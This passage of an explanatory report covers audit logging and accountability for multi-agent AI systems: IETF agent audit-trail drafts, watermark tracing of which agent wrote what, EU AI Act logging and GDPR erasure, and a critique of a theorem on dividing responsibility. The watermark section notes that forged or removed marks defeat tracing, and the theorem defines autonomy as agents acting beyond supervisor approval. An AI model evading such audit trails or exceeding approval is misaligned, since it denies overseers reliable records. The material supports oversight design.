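Companies can join their records only if they use compatible identifiers and formats. Engineers have submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. These proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after at most six months. The two discussed here are individual submissions and neither is a standard, although *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is subtitled "A Standard Logging Format for Autonomous AI Systems".

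Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party record its own part of the task. Their September 2026 draft defines four types of record, for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. Each request carries a small "audit context" in an HTTP header or an access token. This context can include the trace and parent identifiers, the acting agent, the user it acts for, and the chain of delegation.

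An auditor can then check one party's records against another's, such as the payment agent's against the bank's. The draft has no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened, or for operators who all conspire.

Sharif's August 2026 draft gives each session its own hash chain. If an agent starts several tasks in parallel, each task gets a separate session, which avoids having two records link to the same previous record. The original agent's delegation record contains the new session's identifier, the receiving agent's identifier and a fingerprint of the task description.

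Two programs may write the same record with its fields in different orders and so produce different fingerprints. Sharif therefore requires software to write each record in a fixed format before calculating its fingerprint.

The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, mainly to protect privacy, but allows operators to keep them in a separate store. In the payment case, the auditor would need that store to see which words were missing. The delegation record has an optional field for constraints, but this would not help if the harness filled it in from the faulty summary.

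Even records without content can reveal business information. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that a shared trace identifier shows roughly how large a task is, the delegation chain shows who took part, and the parent identifiers show how the participants organised the work. A supplier could learn from these records which other companies its customer uses. A company could replace the chain with an opaque identifier before a request leaves its systems, but an auditor would then need someone who can translate it.

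Fingerprints of short texts can also reveal the texts, because an outsider could fingerprint every likely payment amount, for example, and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest protecting identifiers with keyed fingerprints, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. Two companies could match such fingerprints only if they shared the key, so this protection makes their records harder to join.

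### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Sometimes an auditor has no logs, for example because somebody copied the agents' text into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (March 2026) describes implicit execution tracing, which relies instead on the slight bias that each agent's secret key gives to its word choice.

The pattern of favoured tokens depends on both the key and the preceding text, and the auditor calculates how well each token fits each agent's pattern. A single token proves almost nothing, so the auditor averages the scores over a window:

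$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a).$$

Here $x_j(a)$ is the score of token $j$ for agent $a$, and $w$ is the window length, normally 64 tokens. The auditor then looks for places where the best-fitting agent changes.

The method was 82–87% accurate, compared with 73–77% for the best method that used no marks. An existing way of marking text, adapted to the task, came within about 2 to 7 percentage points of the new method. The marks did not significantly reduce accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems.

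The much lower figure of 21.5–24.5% comes from a harder test on Who&When, in which software had to name the agent that caused a failure after the researchers had removed all the agents' names from the transcript. This left the comparison methods with little chance of success. With the names intact, the same methods found the responsible agent in 35–54% of cases.

Rewriting the text weakens the marks, and heavier rewriting weakens them more. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about 5 points, even though the auditor was told where each agent's contribution began and ended. The method doesn't protect against people who deliberately remove or forge marks, and it requires control over how each agent's model chooses tokens.

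The marks would not solve the payment case. The summary is much shorter than 64 tokens, so the auditor could not attribute it reliably. The auditor also needs to know who left out three words, and even in a longer summary the marks could identify only who wrote the words it contains.

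## What the law requires to be kept and deleted, and who is responsible

European Union law requires some companies to keep logs of their AI systems. It also lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. When a person's name is in both a team's shared memory and its audit trail, both rules can apply to it.

### Who must keep logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) gives examples such as agents that score credit applications, filter CVs, price insurance or triage emergency calls. The Act never mentions agents, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. The article's claim that a developer's agent is probably high-risk is too broad. Paying a company's suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the team in the invented case would probably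 have no duty to keep a log under the Act's logging articles.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise it in use. The Act prescribes particular contents only for remote biometric identification. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, these include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

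Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to keep the system's automatic logs. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

Both articles cover only logs that the company controls. If a deployer's agent delegates work to an agent that another company hosts, the deployer must keep its own logs of the exchange, but neither article requires it to obtain the other company's logs.

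These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. For the second group, the European Commission may also limit several requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal protection.

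A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date may also keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An agent product launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 12, though perhaps not for long, because developers often revise such products.

### What the Act leaves to standards

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require a log to be separate from the agents, tamper-evident or linked to other agents' logs. Standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply. Two logging standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international technical standard, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

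The international draft that went to a vote in November 2025, published in Europe as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, leaves most of the choices in this field open.

| Question | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Draft ISO/IEC 24970 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the log be outside the agents' reach? | No rule | The logging component may be inside or outside the system |
| Must edits be detectable? | No rule | The organisation identifies its own requirements for integrity |
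| Must records link several events? | No rule | Only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible |
| May agents read the log? | No rule | Components of the system may use logs to do their work better |

The last row is nearly the opposite of read isolation. A provider could let its agents read every log entry and still comply with this draft, as long as it met its own security and privacy requirements.

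A log that an operator can silently rewrite might therefore satisfy Article 12 and still be poor evidence. It could still have some evidential value, because a court could compare it with other evidence, such as a bank's records. The Help Net Security article, whose author builds a tool for signing agents' logs, exaggerates when it puts that value at zero.

The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, has a stricter retention rule. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. But the draft defines traceability more narrowly, requiring logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system worked like the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. If the payment team were high-risk, its log could meet this requirement by showing that the right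 software made a supplier payment, even if it didn't show which step lost the condition.

The same draft defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur. This would help with omissions, because a provider could log the absence of an approval check as its own event.

Neither standard was finished in June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a 2026 edition of the international text, with the European version still a final draft. The European logging standard went out for national comments on 28 May 2026. It may then advance quickly, because *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the formal vote if the comment stage goes well.

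*Horizon Scanner* (2026), the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin of 2 December, reports that the first standard cited in the Official Journal under the Act covers quality management. Providers of high-risk agents therefore have no cited standard for logging, with a year left until the first deadline.

### One name in two stores

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their data if, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. The organisation may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. The July 2026 amendment confirms that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR.

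Suppose the supplier in the invented case is a self-employed translator who trades under her own name. The research agent writes her name in the shared notes, and the harness copies that note into an append-only audit trail. Some months later, she asks the company to erase her data.

In the shared notes, it is hard to find every copy of the name. It may have been copied into a summary, a long-term memory and another agent's saved file, and deleting the original note removes none of these. Ancestry links such as MAP-Graph's would lead to many of the copies, but not to a file that an agent saved outside the memory service. A search for her name would also miss an entry such as "the translator we paid by mistake", which may still identify her.

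The name is easier to find in the audit trail but harder to remove, because deleting or editing the record breaks the hash chain, just as a cover-up would. The company can add a record explaining the deletion, but that record must not repeat the name.

Legal requirements may also differ for each store. The company may have to keep proof of the payment for its accounts, or need the log for a dispute over the money. Those reasons rarely apply to the agents' working notes, so the company might have to erase the name from the notes now and from the log years later.

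Different deadlines are easier to meet when the shared notes and the log are stored separately. If software computes the notes from a single log, a person's name erased only from the notes will return at the next rebuild. But with separate stores, erasing the name only from the log means the agents can keep using a fact whose origin nobody can check.

### Erasing content without breaking the record

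A company can keep only a fingerprint (a hash) of each text in the log, as Sharif's draft format does, and hold the text elsewhere. Deleting the text then leaves the chain intact. But someone can still uncover a name or a payment amount by testing guesses against the fingerprint. European data protection authorities concluded in a 2014 opinion on anonymisation that hashing only pseudonymises data, so the result is still personal data. If the company uses keyed fingerprints and then destroys the key, nobody can test guesses any more, but an auditor who finds a copy of the text can no longer confirm that it is genuine.

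The log itself can hold the content if the content is encrypted. The recorder encrypts each text, calculates the chain from the encrypted version, and stores the key elsewhere. To erase the text, the company destroys the key, and the chain still passes every check.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, considered this method for blockchains in 2018. It found that destroying the key makes the data practically inaccessible and comes close to the effect of erasure, although the encrypted data still exist. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in blockchain guidelines released for consultation in April 2025 that an organisation cannot excuse a failure to respect people's rights by saying its technology makes deletion impossible. Both documents concern blockchains, but a company's own append-only log raises the same difficulty, and the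 company has more control over its log than over a blockchain.

Destroying keys works only if the keys are separate and the company finds every copy. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, one key can open a whole batch of records. To erase one translator's name, the company would have to destroy the batch key as well as the record's own key, and it would lose the other records in the batch unless it had saved their individual keys. Destroying the keys would not erase decrypted copies in a search index or an auditor's files.

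The simplest remedy is to set separate retention periods. For example, a company could keep full texts for a year and times, decisions and fingerprints for longer. The GDPR supports this in general terms, because it forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The international draft also supports it. According to VDE, only logs that the company needs for regulatory or legal purposes should go into long-term storage. If the company deletes old records in blocks and saves the last fingerprint of each block, an auditor can still check the records that follow.

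Separate retention periods are the best default because they remove most personal data without anyone having to ask. The company also needs separate encryption keys so that it can meet a justified deletion request that arrives before a period ends. Using fingerprints alone does little to protect privacy.

Any of these remedies can remove a name that an auditor needs to check compliance with a policy. The harness can reduce this loss by storing the result of the check in a separate field, such as "payee on approved list: no". That would preserve the finding without the name, but only if the designer had thought to include the check.

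### The case for mandatory records of hand-offs

An injured person may need records that a company was allowed to delete or never had to create. Anita Srinivasan discusses this problem in a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog. She argues that the emerging rules on AI liability assume a single agent that a developer builds, a deployer integrates and a user directs. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, follows this model. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

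Now suppose that company X's agent chooses company Y's agent for part of a task, and that agent calls one from company Z. No person selected this combination, and the harm may come from the interaction and not from any single agent's output. Srinivasan finds that existing doctrines fit the case badly:

- The rules on **component parts** assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Company X never chose Z's agent, so it is unclear whether X assembled the product.
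- An **employer's or principal's liability** depends on who authorised the action. That chain breaks when agents delegate to each other across companies.
- **Joint liability** could cover all three companies, but a court that wants to divide the fault needs to know what each agent contributed, and often no record shows this.

She therefore proposes that regulators require a record of every hand-off between agents, identifying the acting agent and its developer and including the agent's instructions and output. Each agent would need a verifiable identity linked to its developer, because logs alone cannot connect an action to a company. Legislators would also have to specify how to divide liability among developers. They could make all the developers jointly liable, divide liability in proportion to fault, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that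 developer proves otherwise.

The protocol tests by Liu and colleagues, where a model identified the responsible agents far more accurately with linked records than with the protocols' own logs, support her view on records. Much of the necessary technology already exists, including OpenTelemetry's conventions for tracing agents, but she thinks a legal duty to use it is missing.

But hand-off records alone would not solve the payment case, because the condition was lost earlier, when the harness had the notes summarised. A mandate would have to cover such rewrites as well as messages between agents, and this would create many more records containing personal data.

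Her description also fits open networks of agents better than ordinary business software. A company that signs contracts with two agent vendors has chosen to combine their agents, and the contracts can divide the liability. For open networks, the presumption against the coordinator's developer looks like her most practical option. An injured person could sue without first tracing the whole chain, and the developer would have a strong reason to keep good logs.

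### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and agents, no record could make it possible to divide responsibility properly. Their April 2026 paper starts from four axioms that any fair division among individuals should satisfy:

- **Attributability:** only participants whose actions affected an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
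- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant must bear more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one agent, so that each influences the other. It also requires the agents in such loops to be highly autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two measures for each agent. Executive autonomy, $\alpha^X$, is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy, $\alpha^E$, is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The lowest product among these agents is

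$$\Lambda = \min_m \left(\alpha^X_m \cdot \alpha^E_m\right).$$

The proof takes an outcome that depends only on the participants in the smallest loop, of whom there are $n$. By attributability, nobody else can bear responsibility for it. A lemma then states that no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above $1-\Lambda$, because each depends on an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from the others. Foreseeability caps every share at that level, and completeness requires the shares $\rho_i$ to add up to 1:

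$$1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i \le n(1-\Lambda).$$

This is impossible if $\Lambda$ is greater than $1 - 1/n$, the threshold the paper calls the Accountability Horizon. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

In one example, a user reads two agents' reports and adjusts the payment rules, and the agents adapt to the changes. The loop has three participants, so the threshold is about 0.67. If the less autonomous agent scores 0.875 for executive autonomy and 0.8 for epistemic autonomy, $\Lambda$ is 0.7. Each participant can then bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 90%, and nobody can take the remaining 10%.

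The original payment case has no such loop because the user gives one instruction and the work passes from step to step. But shared notes can easily create one, for example if the user edits them mid-task in response to what the agents write.

If the theorem is right, an audit trail cannot close the gap, because reading it afterwards does not change what the participants could foresee when they acted. Information that the supervisor receives during the task can help, because it makes the agents' beliefs less independent of the supervisor's and so lowers $\Lambda$. A shared context that the supervisor can follow would therefore do more for accountability than a sealed log.

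### What the proof leaves open

The inequality is sound, but the lemma behind it is not. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive the cap on foresight from how little the participants know about each other. But a participant who knows nothing about the others can still predict a common outcome. Suppose that whether the payment goes through depends only on the loop. Any participant's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more. With $\Lambda$ at 0.7, the lemma would limit each to 30%.

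The axioms do conflict for rare outcomes, but the conflict can arise without autonomous agents. Suppose someone working alone knowingly takes a 1% risk of starting a fire, and the fire breaks out. Under the foreseeability axiom, that person could bear at most 1% of the responsibility, while the completeness axiom requires 100%. Most people would hold the person fully responsible. In law, foreseeability usually concerns whether a reasonable person would have guarded against the risk, and it does not set a percentage limit on blame.

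The fire also contradicts the paper's claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold. The claim assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 100%, which Tibebu and Shemtaga do not derive from the model. Their 3,000 simulated groups behaved exactly as predicted, but the simulation calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula. They acknowledge that the simulation tests only internal consistency and that nobody has yet measured these kinds of autonomy in deployed systems.

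The strongest objection, which would apply even if the proof were flawless, is that courts often assign responsibility without measuring anyone's causal share. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake because of its role, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, extends the manufacturer's strict liability to software. If several companies are liable for the same damage, an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

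Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this kind of joint liability in support of completeness, because the law does not leave part of a harm unassigned. But joint liability violates their foreseeability axiom, since a company may have to pay for all of a harm that it could only partly foresee. They also cite it as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability they recommend above the threshold. So even on their own account, the theorem rules out only one way of dividing responsibility among individuals.

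Role-based rules determine who must compensate the victim, but that party is not always the one to blame. A person usually can't be punished unless they were personally at fault. A company that has paid the full amount may also seek a contribution from the other liable parties, and will then need evidence of what their agents did.

In the invented payment case, the new directive would not help the company recover its 18,400 euros, because the directive compensates people, not companies. If the company cannot get the money back from the supplier, it might claim against the vendor of the harness. That claim would depend on its contract with the vendor and on whether it had kept both the summary and the notes written before it.
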